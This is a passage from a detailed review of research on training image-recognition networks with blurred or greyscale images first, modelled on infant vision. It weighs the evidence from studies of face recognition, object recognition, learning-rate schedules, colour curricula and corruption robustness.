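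The sharp-only network had one advantage in this comparison. It had trained on sharp faces for 500 epochs, while the blur-first network had done so for only 250, and nothing in the description of the new tasks suggests that their pictures were blurred. Including the mixed network would have made the comparison fairer, because it had seen as many sharp faces as the blur-first network.

A more serious limitation is that none of these tasks isolates the cataract patients' difficulty, which is in judging the spacing of facial features. A network can learn to name 438 people, or to tell a kitchen from a bedroom, partly from local detail. Experimenters could give the networks the patients' tests, such as comparing pairs of faces that differ only in the position of the eyes and mouth. The transfer results are good evidence against the idea that broad filters are better features in general, but weaker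 evidence about the specific skill the hypothesis was meant to explain.

### Whether mixed training is a fair model of a child

Katzhendler and Weinshall published a two-page version of their critique as a letter, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019), in the journal that had carried the original paper, and Vogelsang's group published a reply. One objection to the fifth schedule, mixed training, is that no newborn could experience it, because it includes perfectly sharp images from the first step and a newborn's visual system cannot resolve them. A mixed start was therefore never an option in evolution, and the success of mixed training does not show that babies would be better off with sharper sight.

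That is a good reason not to treat mixed training as a model of normal infancy. But Katzhendler and Weinshall used mixed training to represent a child after cataract surgery. Their model of normal infancy was the network that saw only blurred faces for 250 epochs before mixed training began. The objection does not apply to that network, so a defence of the simulation also has to explain why it did worse than the network without a blurred phase.

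Two differences between the children and the network give better grounds for doubting the comparison. The children whom Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues followed had an average acuity of about 20/178 even years after surgery, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.2 on a 100-pixel image. So they never saw anything as sharp as the clear photographs in the sharp-only and mixed schedules. A closer model would start with almost no visual input, move to moderate blur and stay there. A ten-year-old's brain is also very different from a network with random weights.

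The simulation also weakens Vogelsang and colleagues' claim that the missing-blur account is more parsimonious than a critical period. They argued that the sharpness of the first images would be enough to explain the deficit. But in the network, blur broadens the filters whenever it arrives, and children see many blurred faces after surgery. If the brain worked the same way, the children should gradually acquire whatever they had missed. Their brains may have become too rigid to benefit, but that would be a critical period for blurred input instead of for faces, and the account would no longer be the simpler explanation.

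Neither side treats the network as decisive evidence about people. Pawan Sinha, the senior researcher on the 2018 paper, urged caution in using such networks as stand-ins for human vision, though the National Eye Institute also quoted him as saying that their early layers respond in strikingly similar ways to the early visual system. Katzhendler and Weinshall concluded that the hypothesis might still be true of humans, but that this kind of simulation does not support it. Their conclusion seems right, so the case for early blur in human development rests mainly on evidence from patients and infants.

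### Whether an engineer should train in this order

The 2018 paper also made a claim about engineering, and Sinha described the findings as pointing to "a superior strategy for training deep neural networks". This claim was based on a comparison with sharp-only training, which had long been the usual practice. Blur-first training performed better over a range of blur. But an engineer is not limited to what a newborn can see and can show a network any image at any time. The real alternative is therefore to include blurred images in ordinary training, which none of the original four schedules did.

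When Katzhendler and Weinshall included mixed training, it was more accurate than blur-first training at every level of blur and required the same number of training steps. Blur-first training doesn't save computation either, because a blurred picture has as many pixels as a sharp one. The evidence is limited to one old network design and one collection of faces, so a modern face recognition system might behave differently. But the 2018 experiment gives no reason to expect that, so anyone who wanted to use blur-first training would need a reason from elsewhere.

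*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* describes a version of mixed training in which each picture is blurred with a σ of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, chosen with equal probability. A milder version uses clear pictures much more often than blurred ones. An engineer can adjust these proportions to match the images the system will process in use, and doesn't have to decide when to switch from blurred to sharp images.

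The original group has moved some way towards this view. Its 2024 review, *Butterfly effects in perceptual development*, still presented the limits of early perception as a guide to more robust and effective training. In their 2025 study of plasticity, Vogelsang and colleagues acknowledged that mixed schedules have proved more effective than developmental ones for robust object recognition. They also reported that the benefits of early blur last fairly well when a network learns faces, but much less well for everyday objects. Faces may therefore have been an unusually favourable first test case. All faces share one layout, so a network that has learned the coarse arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth can continue to use it when the images become sharper.

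## Blurred images first for everyday objects

Unlike faces, everyday objects don't share a layout. A teapot, a hare and a sports car share few coarse features, and telling two breeds of dog apart may depend on the texture of their coats. If early blur makes vision robust in general, blur-first training should help networks with objects like these too. Four research groups tested this between 2021 and 2023. Three found that networks lost nearly all their tolerance of blur once they trained on sharp images, while one found that early blur improved accuracy on sharp images. In 2025, supporters of the adaptive initial degradation hypothesis tried to prevent the loss of blur tolerance by slowing the networks' learning partway through training.

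### The same curriculum for faces and objects

Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, used the same sequence of blur levels to train one copy of AlexNet on faces and another on objects. The first learned to name 395 celebrities from about 46,000 photographs, and the second learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories from about 1.2 million. All the pictures were grey and 224 pixels wide. The blur started at a σ of 8, which corresponds to about 20/540 vision by Lu and colleagues' formula, and then fell to 4, 2, 1 and 0. Each stage lasted 100 epochs for faces and 10 for objects, because ImageNet has about ten times as many pictures per category.

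The face network kept its tolerance of blur. After the second stage, it recognized faces at every level of blur, including sharp photographs, which it had not yet seen. The later stages made it slightly better with sharp faces and slightly worse with the most blurred ones. At σ = 12 and 16, which was more blur than it had trained on, the fully trained network did better than a network trained only on sharp faces. As blur increased, its accuracy fell about as much as that of 20 people who took the same test.

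The object network lost its ability to recognise heavily blurred objects as training moved to sharper images. After the first stage, it correctly named 19.2% of objects blurred with a σ of 8. After the next stage, at a σ of 4, its accuracy on those objects fell to 0.37%, where guessing would give 0.1%. The same happened at each later stage, and the finished network was hardly better with blurred objects than one trained only on sharp images.

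Jang and Tong checked several possible explanations. VGG-19, a deeper network with more capacity, showed the same pattern. Photographs of objects contain more fine detail than photographs of faces, but giving the object photographs the same average mix of spatial frequencies as the faces made no difference. Recognizing people also means telling very similar things apart, so the researchers trained networks on 116 breeds of dog or 52 species of bird. Those networks didn't stay robust to heavy blur either, nor did one that only had to tell animate things from inanimate ones.

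Two other groups found similar results. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, trained MobileNet, a compact 28-layer network, on ImageNet. They first filtered out detail finer than about 6 cycles across the picture, then raised the limit to 18, 30 and 48 before showing the network unfiltered pictures. Accuracy on the blurriest pictures dropped to 0% as soon as the first stage ended.

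In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023), Sou Yoshihara, Taiki Fukiage and Shin'ya Nishida used an easier task with 16 broad categories. They reduced the blur from a σ of 4 to 0 over 40 epochs, then trained on sharp images for another 20. These networks were barely better at recognising blurred objects than networks trained only on sharp images. Longer training and different initial learning rates didn't help, and with 1,000 categories even the small advantage disappeared.

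### Why sharp images overwrite coarse features

By the time the blur had fallen to a σ of 4, Jang and Tong's face network classified nearly all its training pictures correctly, so it had little left to learn from sharper ones. The object network still made many errors, and each new stage added finer detail that could reduce them, so training kept changing its weights. Because the training set no longer contained heavily blurred pictures, the loss function did not include the network's growing errors on them.

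Jang and Tong saw this in the networks' units when they showed each network striped patterns of different widths and recorded which widths each unit responded to most. In the face network, these preferences changed between the first and second stages and then stayed stable in all five convolutional layers. The object network's preferences moved towards finer patterns during training, and its first-layer filters shrank until they were no larger than those of a network trained only on sharp objects.

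It isn't certain that faces themselves make the difference. A network can learn 46,000 pictures more easily than 1.2 million, partly by memorizing them. But the face network also recognized new photographs at every level of blur, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. The size of the dataset can't be either, because the bird network did not become robust, even though 52 species at ImageNet's usual number of pictures per category would provide only about 60,000 pictures. The more likely explanation is that coarse information is enough to tell people apart but not objects.

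Even so, it is odd that the object networks forgot so completely, because a sharp picture contains all the coarse information in the blurred version and a network could go on using it. Avberšek and colleagues suggest that features compete to some extent during learning, so that relying more on one means relying less on another. They cite experiments in which two features of a picture both predicted its label, and the network came to rely on one and suppress the other. Coarse shape may have become redundant in the same way once fine detail was available.

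One of their own tests suggests that the network kept some of the coarse features it learned early, but that these no longer affected its answer. They made hybrid pictures by combining the coarse content of one image with the fine content of another. In the network trained from coarse to fine, activity still depended on the coarse content in a middle layer, but not in the final layer, which the network uses to choose a category.

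Early blur can also do lasting damage. Achille and colleagues reported in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that if blur continues for too long, a network never becomes as accurate on sharp images as one trained on them from the start. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Even 160 epochs of clear images after the degraded phase did not fully repair the damage, but resetting the learning rate to its high initial value at the switch to clear images removed most of it.

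Pawlak's remedy, a high learning rate, helps the network recover from a blurred start, but it also lets sharp images more easily overwrite what the network learned from blurred ones. A low rate should protect those coarse features, but may leave the network worse at using fine detail.

### Better category learning after early blur

Omisa Jinsi, Margaret Henderson and Michael Tarr reported a more favourable result in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (2023). They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has over 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories such as "dog" and "table". The blur started at a σ of 5 and fell almost to zero over the first 50 of 300 epochs. They trained ten copies of each network with different random starting weights.

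When the pictures were grey, networks that started with blurred pictures became more accurate than those trained only on sharp ones. When the blur was reduced steadily, the advantage appeared around epoch 25 and lasted to the end of training. The advantage also carried over when the researchers trained the finished networks further on a new task, classifying sharp ImageNet pictures into both broad categories and narrow ones such as breeds of dog.

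This result is compatible with the evidence of forgetting, because Jinsi and colleagues did not test whether the finished networks could still recognize blurred objects. They tested each network on pictures with the same blur as its current training pictures, so from epoch 50 onwards the test pictures were practically sharp. A blurred start could give a network better weights from which to learn sharp images even if it then forgot how to handle blur.

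The designs also differed in other ways, as this comparison shows.

| Study | Object pictures | Epochs with blur | Main measure | Effect of starting with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Tong | ImageNet, 1,000 categories, grey | 40 of 50 | Accuracy across levels of blur | Almost none by the end |
| Avberšek and colleagues | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 400 of 500 | Accuracy across levels of detail | None on the coarsest pictures |
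| Yoshihara and colleagues | ImageNet, 16 broad categories, colour | 40 of 60 | Accuracy across levels of blur | Very small gain |
| Jinsi and colleagues | Ecoset, 565 everyday categories, grey or colour | 50 of 300 | Accuracy on sharp pictures | Gain with grey pictures only |

The short blurred phase probably matters, because in the other three studies blur took up at least two-thirds of training and left much less time to learn from sharp images. Jinsi and colleagues chose 50 epochs because that length gave the most robust results in pilot tests of up to 300 epochs. Their dataset may matter too. They argue that overall shape is a good guide to everyday categories, whereas ImageNet mixes these with breeds and species that differ mainly in detail.

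The benefit depended on unusual conditions. Networks trained on colour pictures were more accurate than those trained on grey ones, but early blur gave the colour-trained networks little or no advantage. Jinsi and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, because in initial tests with a standard learning-rate schedule, networks performed similarly whether or not they started with blur. They suggest that the schedule made learning so efficient that there was little room for improvement. Engineers normally use both colour and a learning-rate schedule, so this experiment gives them little reason to add early blur.

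The study also does not show whether the order of the pictures was responsible. The networks with a blurred start were trained for 50 epochs on altered pictures that the others did not get, and altered pictures can help a network learn regardless of when they appear in training. The study had no mixed schedule or shuffled-order control to separate the effect of order from the effect of the altered pictures themselves.

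### Keeping blurred images in the training set

The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to keep showing the network blurred images, as Katzhendler and Weinshall did with faces. Avberšek and colleagues tried keeping some pictures from all the earlier stages in each new one. The network correctly named 32% of the coarsest pictures, compared with 0% for networks trained only on unfiltered pictures. On a ten-category version of the test, it scored about 10 percentage points higher on these pictures than 28 people did. It was less accurate on unfiltered pictures (51% against 60%), but it had also trained on far fewer of them.

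Avberšek and colleagues called this schedule mixed training, but it kept the developmental order, starting with only the coarsest pictures and then adding finer ones. Their results show that coarse pictures need to stay in the training set, but not whether starting with them helped. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) later replayed earlier blur levels in a similar way.

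Yoshihara and colleagues also trained networks without ordering the pictures by blur, instead blurring a random half of every batch. Over a wide range of blur, these networks matched the accuracy of 170 people tested online. A sharp picture and its blurred copy produced similar activity throughout the convolutional layers, whereas in a network trained only on sharp pictures the similarity declined from layer to layer.

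However, this robustness depended partly on which categories the network had seen blurred. When the researchers left out the blurred pictures of just one category, the network recognized 19% of blurred pictures from that category, compared with 78% for the others. Guessing would give about 6%. When they left out the blurred pictures for half the categories, accuracy on blurred pictures from that half fell to 5%. The network may have learned that a blurred picture always belonged to one of the other categories. Training a system on blurred examples of some objects therefore may not make it robust for all of them.

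The most extensive test of mixed training is *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), also by Jang and Tong. They trained eight convolutional networks on ImageNet in three ways: with sharp pictures only, with occasional mild blur, or with frequent strong blur.

Training with blur significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruptions in an extended version of ImageNet-C. The networks trained with strong blur did much better on several kinds of random noise, although they had never trained on noise. They were also more accurate on pixelated and compressed images. These gains are evidence of more general robustness, but strong blur did not help with reduced contrast, altered colour saturation, spatter or simulated weather.

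Training on strongly blurred images gave networks no protection against fog. This is disappointing because Avberšek and colleagues had suggested that their findings could be useful for self-driving cars, since fog removes fine detail much as blur does. *FastDINOv2* (2025) classes the benchmark's fog, along with frost, brightness and contrast, as a corruption that mainly affects low spatial frequencies. Blur-trained networks rely on those frequencies, which may explain the result.

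Strong blur also increased shape bias. When shape and texture conflicted, the networks classified images by shape more than 60% of the time, still well below the human level. Yoshihara and colleagues had found only a small increase with their mixed schedule, and almost none with 1,000 categories. Stronger blur may partly explain the difference, since the 2024 study used a σ of up to 8 and theirs only up to 4.

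The 2024 study also compared the networks with brain scans of ten people who had looked at sharp and filtered pictures of objects. It tested whether pictures that produced similar brain activity also produced similar activity in each network. The blur-trained networks matched the scans better in both early and later visual areas. They also predicted the activity of single neurons more accurately in the first two visual areas of monkeys, but not in two later areas. The monkeys had seen only sharp pictures, so the better match did not depend on blurred test images.

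Jang and Tong conclude that blur matters to human vision because people encounter it throughout life. Their results fit this view, but their study had no blur-first network for comparison. It therefore shows that a network can gain these benefits without a developmental order, but not whether the right order could add to them.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) took a large image model that was already trained and blurred the test pictures. Its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, the human level, and its errors overlapped more with people's. But its accuracy on altered images fell from 78% to 72%. This complicates the evidence from shape bias, because a network can appear to rely on shape without any blurred training, just because its input lacks texture. Blur-trained networks may get a similar effect from filters that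 respond less to fine detail.

### Slower learning after the blurred phase

By 2025 it was clear that the main problem with blur-first training was that networks forgot what they had learned from blurred objects. Vogelsang and colleagues lowered the learning rate halfway through training to test whether declining plasticity would reduce this forgetting. Avberšek's and Yoshihara's groups had also used falling learning rates, but had not systematically compared them with constant ones.

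The researchers combined four training schedules with six learning-rate conditions. Each schedule lasted 100 epochs, with images that were clear throughout, blurred throughout, blurred then clear, or clear then blurred. The blur had a σ of 4, and the two-part schedules switched after 50 epochs. In three conditions, the learning rate stayed constant at 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. In the other three, it fell after epoch 50, from 0.01 to 0.001, from 0.01 to 0.0001, or from 0.001 to 0.0001. For the main results, the researchers trained three copies of AlexNet with different random starting weights.

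With constant learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, the network trained on blurred images first generalized best across sharp and blurred objects, while the network trained in the reverse order had no such advantage. This result is more encouraging than those of the earlier studies, which found that almost none of the benefit lasted. But the reverse-order network had just trained on only blurred images for 50 epochs, so forgetting probably explains part of its poor result. The blur-first network also fell far short of recognizing objects equally well at every level of blur.

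Lowering the learning rate helped the blur-first network mainly with blurred images, as the researchers had predicted, but the gain was at most 6 percentage points. Protection of early learning may explain only part of this gain, because a falling learning rate often helps training in general. The network trained on clear and then blurred images also improved slightly on blurred ones, which it had seen most recently, and networks that saw only one kind of image improved a little too. In ResNet, a more modern design, the effect was smaller still and less specific to the blur-first schedule.

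The researchers then looked for a version of the curriculum in which lower plasticity would matter more. Shortening the blurred phase to between 10 and 40 epochs did not clearly change the benefit, nor did lowering the rate before or after the switch to sharp images. Gradually reducing the blur, the rate or both also made little difference. The choice of timing therefore probably does not explain the small effect.

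The first-layer filters also changed only slightly. With a falling rate, 57 of 96 were tuned to coarser patterns than their counterparts in the constant-rate network. Chance would produce about 48, so this is weak evidence that the falling rate better preserved the early tuning. When the experiment used grey images instead of blurred ones, 86 of 96 filters stayed closer to their early grey tuning, but the gains in accuracy were again modest.

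One reason may be that the early layers settle quickly. Vogelsang and colleagues tracked how much each layer's weights changed from one epoch to the next, and found that the early layers stabilized before the later ones even at a constant learning rate. Lowering the rate for the whole network at epoch 50 may therefore do little to protect early layers that have nearly stopped changing. The researchers suggest freezing selected weights or layers at different times, which would be closer to the brain, where areas that process simple features lose plasticity first.

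The study gives the hypothesis some support, since starting with blur helped more than lowering the learning rate did. But it does not show that blur-first training is the best choice for objects. Vogelsang and colleagues accept that mixed training has worked better, and they describe their own blur-first networks as probably inferior to networks trained that way. They did not test a mixed schedule, so the size of the difference under their conditions is unknown.

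## Grey images before colour images

Object-recognition networks soon forget what they learn from blurred pictures, but they keep much more of what they learn from grey ones. The main evidence comes from *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, which Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang, Priti Gupta and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. They tested Project Prakash patients on colour and grey pictures, then trained AlexNet on both kinds in different orders.

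### Recognition without colour after late surgery

Gupta had noticed that newly sighted children often described objects by their colour. The Hindu's *Brains that don’t see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024) describes how the team followed this up. Patients aged 8 to 26 named pictures of everyday things, such as a tree or a bus, first in grey and then in colour. They also judged which of two coloured discs had the lighter hue, and did well at this even barely two days after surgery. They therefore seem to start with good colour vision and skip the nearly colourless phase of infancy.

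According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, children with normal sight recognized the grey pictures as well as the coloured ones, but the patients did significantly worse without colour. The researchers suggested that the patients had come to depend on colour because they never had to manage without it.

Thomas Wallis and Joshua Martin reanalysed the same data in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition* (2025) and reached a different conclusion. The original analysis compared the two groups by the percentage points each person gained when colour was available. But some people with normal sight already named nearly every grey picture correctly, so they had little room to gain. Wallis and Martin used the odds of a correct answer instead. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts about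 as much as a rise from 50% to 68%, because both roughly double the odds. The difference between the groups then disappeared. Depending on the prior assumptions, the data were between 3 and 33 times more likely under a model in which colour helped both groups equally than under one in which the benefit differed.

Henrik Singmann, who refereed Wallis and Martin's paper, ran both kinds of analysis and found the group difference in only one. He argued that neither is clearly the right choice, and Wallis and Martin accept in the final paper that their conclusion depends on which one is used. The evidence that late-sighted patients rely unusually heavily on colour is therefore weak. But the reanalysis doesn't show that the groups are alike either. Under some of its assumptions, the effect of colour on the odds could plausibly differ between the groups by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

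Another problem, which Wallis and Martin pointed out in an earlier draft, is that everyone saw the grey pictures first, so practice could have improved the colour scores. The patients had more room to improve than people who were already near 100%, so practice might have given the patients a larger gap between grey and colour scores even if they used colour no more than anyone else.

Gupta has suggested that patients might benefit from spending a few hours at a time in a room without colour. She said that researchers would need to try this in animals first.

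### Four orders of grey and colour

The researchers trained copies of AlexNet on four schedules: colour throughout, grey throughout, grey then colour, and colour then grey. The colour-only network, which modelled the patients, did well on colour pictures but poorly on grey ones and on pictures with altered hues. The grey-then-colour network recognized both grey and colour pictures accurately and handled changes of hue.

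The colour-then-grey network did worse on grey pictures than the grey-then-colour network, although it had trained on them more recently. Forgetting could explain the reversed schedule's poor results with blur, but here it would have favoured the colour-then-grey network, so this result is better evidence that order matters. MIT News reports that networks that began with colour did change their approach when they were given grey pictures, but not enough to catch up.

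Vogelsang and colleagues repeated the four schedules in their 2025 study of plasticity. The grey-then-colour network again generalized better than the colour-only and colour-then-grey networks, and its advantage was larger than the one for blur. However, the colour-then-grey network's results varied widely between training runs. With only three runs per condition, its average score and the size of the order effect are uncertain.

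AlexNet may also make colour seem more of a problem than it is for newer networks. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) tested 88 trained networks on colour pictures, grey pictures and grey pictures at a fifth of the normal contrast. Accuracy changed very little for 76 of them, but the other twelve, including AlexNet, scored below 50% on the faint grey pictures. Colour changes still affect some newer networks, however. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, found that an ordinary ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.9% to 62.4% when they removed colour, and that rotating the hues by certain angles also sharply reduced it.

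### Why grey features survive colour training

A grey picture contains most of what a network needs to recognize an object. A standard conversion, which Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, used, replaces the three colour values of each pixel with a single brightness:

brightness = 0.29 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Converting an image to grey removes the difference between a red and a green of equal brightness, but it preserves outlines, shading and fine texture. Blurring removes the fine detail that often distinguishes one object from another.

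First-layer filters trained on grey images still detect most of the same edges in colour images, because most edges between objects involve a change in brightness as well as colour. Each filter has separate weights for red, green and blue at each position. Singh and colleagues copied the brightness value into all three channels, the usual way to feed a grey image to a colour network. The three weights at a position then multiply the same number, so each training step adjusts them by the same amount. The filter can therefore learn to detect a light-dark edge, but it cannot learn to respond more strongly to one colour than to another.

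Results from networks trained on only one kind of picture support this explanation. In the plasticity study, networks trained only on grey pictures also did well on colour ones, while networks trained only on blurred pictures did badly on sharp ones. A network that switches from grey to colour therefore makes relatively few new errors, so training changes its weights little. Switching from blurred to sharp produces many more errors, and the larger weight changes that follow make the network forget.

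The success of grey-only training also makes the developmental order seem less important. If a network can learn to recognize colour pictures without seeing any, then much of the robustness comes from training on grey pictures, whether or not colour pictures follow. The colour phase does seem to help with certain sets of images and with visual tasks other than recognition, for which Vogelsang and colleagues mention specific advantages over grey-only training.

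Face recognition is an extreme case. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2024), in *Our Deep CNN Face Matchers Have Developed Achromatopsia*, found that networks trained only on grey faces were about as accurate on colour photographs as networks trained in colour. A longer version, *What's color got to do with it?* (2023), attributes this to the colour of one person's skin varying so much between photographs from the web that it reveals little about identity. When the researchers restricted a network's first layer to a single filter, it learned to convert the picture to grey.

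Colour matters more in some tasks than in others. *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* summarizes experiments by Buhrmester and colleagues, who trained networks on colour images and tested them on grey ones. Errors rose by about 8% on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all in detecting people. The losses were larger on datasets with more colour-dependent categories. If features learned from grey images persist through later colour training because they remain useful, they should persist less well for categories that colour defines, such as ripe and unripe fruit.

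### Blurred grey images before sharp colour ones

Infants have poor acuity and poor colour vision at the same time, so Vogelsang and colleagues combined the two limits in their 2025 study of the parvo-magno distinction. They trained AlexNet on blurred grey pictures (σ = 4) for 100 epochs, then on sharp colour ones for another 100. They trained the comparison network on sharp colour pictures for all 200 epochs. Each network was trained five times from different random weights.

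The researchers wanted to explain a division in the visual systems of mammals, in which two main groups of cells carry signals from the eye towards the cortex. Magnocellular cells have large receptive fields, respond quickly and are mostly insensitive to colour. Parvocellular cells respond to finer detail, and most of them respond to colour. The researchers proposed that magnocellular cells might acquire their properties from the blurred, colourless input of early infancy, and parvocellular cells from the richer input that follows.

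They looked for similar groups among the network's 48 first-layer filters and gave each filter two scores. The colour score measured how much its red, green and blue weights differed. The other score was its average spatial frequency, in which each frequency f counts in proportion to its strength A(f) in the filter:

average frequency = Σ A(f) × f ÷ Σ A(f)

The blurred-grey-first network developed a cluster of filters that scored low on both measures, and the researchers call these filters magnocellular-like. Its other filters varied more. Some responded to fine patterns, some to colour and some to both, so they resemble parvocellular cells less closely, although real parvocellular cells also vary. The comparison network had no magnocellular-like cluster, and its few colourless filters responded to fine patterns.

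The cluster did not depend on the exact schedule. It still appeared when colour arrived before sharpness, as it may in infants, and when the sharp colour phase was twice as long. It also appeared when half the filters could learn only during the second phase.

This shows that a network can develop a rough version of the division without separate built-in pathways, but not that babies do. The researchers accept that some of the division may exist before a baby sees any patterns. They also note that early blindness harms late-sighted patients' perception of changes over time less than it harms their spatial vision. This is hard to reconcile with their account, which implies that patients who missed the blurred, colourless phase should have trouble with rapid changes, because magnocellular cells handle those.

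### Shape bias and the ablation test

The network trained first on blurred grey images also relied more on shape. *An account of the genesis of the parvo- and magnocellular division* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, gives the figures for images whose shape and texture conflict.

| Network | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias from these figures |
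|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp colour throughout | 22.4% | 23.4% | 0.49 |
| Blurred grey, then sharp colour | 31.1% | 10.0% | 0.76 |
| The same, without its 10 least colourful filters | 7.8% | 4.3% | 0.64 |
| The same, without its 10 most colourful filters | 23.4% | 10.2% | 0.70 |

The curriculum raised shape bias from 0.49 to 0.76. This was mostly because the network gave fewer texture answers, but it also named the correct shape more often.

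The researchers removed, or ablated, some of the finished network's filters to find out which were responsible for its shape bias. In the 2025 paper, they report that removing fewer than a quarter of the filters, starting with the least colour-sensitive, eliminated the bias. Removing as many of the most colour-sensitive filters had a much smaller effect. They suggest that the magnocellular-like filters support the network's preference for shape.

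The conference figures suggest that the network depends on its ten least colourful filters for recognition in general, so the ablation is weak evidence that these filters specifically produce the preference for shape. Without them, the network classified 7.8% of images by shape and 4.3% by texture. Random guessing among the 16 categories would match each cue about 6% of the time, so the network could hardly recognize anything, and its shape bias of 0.64 means little.

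The study also doesn't establish what caused the higher shape bias. Its only comparison network never saw blurred or grey pictures, so the difference could come from seeing such pictures at all rather than seeing them first, and either the blur or the lack of colour could be responsible. Exposure alone is a plausible explanation, because mixed training with strong blur also raised shape bias in Jang and Tong's networks. Networks trained on the curriculum also needed more epochs to reach stable performance.

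### Comparison with random greyscale augmentation

Random greyscale augmentation is a simple existing way to make networks less dependent on colour. It turns each picture grey with a fixed probability throughout training, which makes it the colour equivalent of mixed training with blur. The main experiments do not compare it with a grey-first curriculum.

| Experiment | Comparison schedules | Mixed or shuffled control |
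|---|---|---|
| *Science* study, 2024 | Colour only, grey only, colour then grey | None |
| Plasticity study, 2025 | Colour only, grey only, colour then grey | None |
| Parvo-magno study, 2025 | Sharp colour only | None |

Munshi, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Biomimetic-inspired resilient learning*, trained a face recognition network, FaceNet-512, on six schedules, including a random mixture of grey and colour pictures. The two grey-to-colour schedules improved accuracy across a range of colour shifts, and introducing colour gradually worked better than switching abruptly. But their conference abstract does not report whether either schedule beat the random mixture.

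Other experiments show that networks can become less dependent on colour without starting on grey pictures. Singh and colleagues took networks already trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, trained them further with random colour changes and swapped colour channels, and then finished training on normal colours. The networks still relied less on colour after this final phase, but they were no more accurate on normal pictures.

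Kihara and colleagues instead used colour pictures to train a ResNet-34 to imitate a second network, which had learned from a camera that records only changes in brightness. Removing colour lowered the ResNet-34's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for an ordinary network. However, the ResNet-34 was 4.2 points less accurate than the ordinary network on colour pictures, so it was only 2.2 points more accurate on grey ones.

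Relying too little on colour can also be a problem. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. Simple augmentation meant to help a model cope with changes in lighting taught it to ignore colour, because the standard training tasks rarely required it to distinguish objects of the same shape. Such a model may do well on benchmarks but still pick up the wrong block when asked for the red one of an otherwise identical pair. A curriculum that ends with colour images might avoid this, but only if the later training includes tasks that require colour.

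## A blur curriculum with replay, tested on image corruptions

Networks that learn from blurred objects and then from sharp ones soon lose their tolerance of blur. To prevent this, Ankita Raj and three colleagues designed the Visual Acuity Curriculum, which keeps bringing back blurred images during training. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, they report that it makes networks more robust to many kinds of image corruption, and that it works better than adding blurred images at random throughout training. Their results support the first claim but barely support the second.

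### How the schedule works

The experimenter chooses the number of epochs and the strongest blur. The first fifth of the epochs use mostly blurred images. During that time, the blur level σ halves from one stage to the next until it reaches 1, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, which loosely imitates how infant acuity develops. The remaining epochs use mostly sharp images.

For CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, Raj and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and started with a σ of 2. The first 40 epochs split into stages of 13 and 27, which gives this schedule of epochs and blur levels:

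{(13, 2), (27, 1), (160, 0)}

A σ of 2 blurs such small images severely. It halves the contrast of stripes that repeat three times across the image and leaves about 6% of the contrast of stripes that repeat six times. By Lu and colleagues' formula, it corresponds to about 20/940 vision, worse than a newborn's.

The schedule is misleading on its own, because the last stage also contains blurred images. For each training picture, the program picks a blur level at random from all those reached so far, in proportion to the length of their stages. Raj and colleagues call this replay. If n_j is the number of epochs in stage j, then during stage k:

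share of images at blur level j = n_j ÷ (n_1 + … + n_k)

In the first 13 epochs, every image is blurred with a σ of 2. In the next 27, 32.5% of the images have a σ of 2 and the rest have a σ of 1. In the last 160, 6.5% have a σ of 2, 13.5% have a σ of 1, and 80% are sharp. Over the whole of training, about 36% of the images are blurred, 16% with a σ of 2 and 20% with a σ of 1.

The curriculum is therefore a short blurred phase followed by mixed training. Katzhendler and Weinshall used much the same design to model a child with normal sight. In their face experiments, that design did worse than mixed training alone.

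### Gains on damaged images, losses on clean ones

The researchers tested networks on 15 corruptions at five severity levels and took the plain average of the error rates. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories. For ImageNet-100, the blur started at a σ of 8. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Clean error, standard | Clean error, curriculum | Corruption error, standard | Corruption error, curriculum |
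|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-Conv | 6.13 | 6.77 | 31.19 | 27.83 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.24 | 6.92 | 25.03 | 18.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 6.55 | 10.37 | 28.67 | 20.37 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | 14.66 | 16.90 | 33.03 | 29.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 7.07 | 7.66 | 17.00 | 16.39 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 13.12 | 15.24 | 53.66 | 49.23 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 10.96 | 15.98 | 51.86 | 49.03 |

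The curriculum lowered corruption error and raised clean error in all seven comparisons. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three runs, while each ImageNet-100 figure comes from a single run. ConvNeXt, the most modern design, was already the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks, and its corruption error fell by only 0.61 points.

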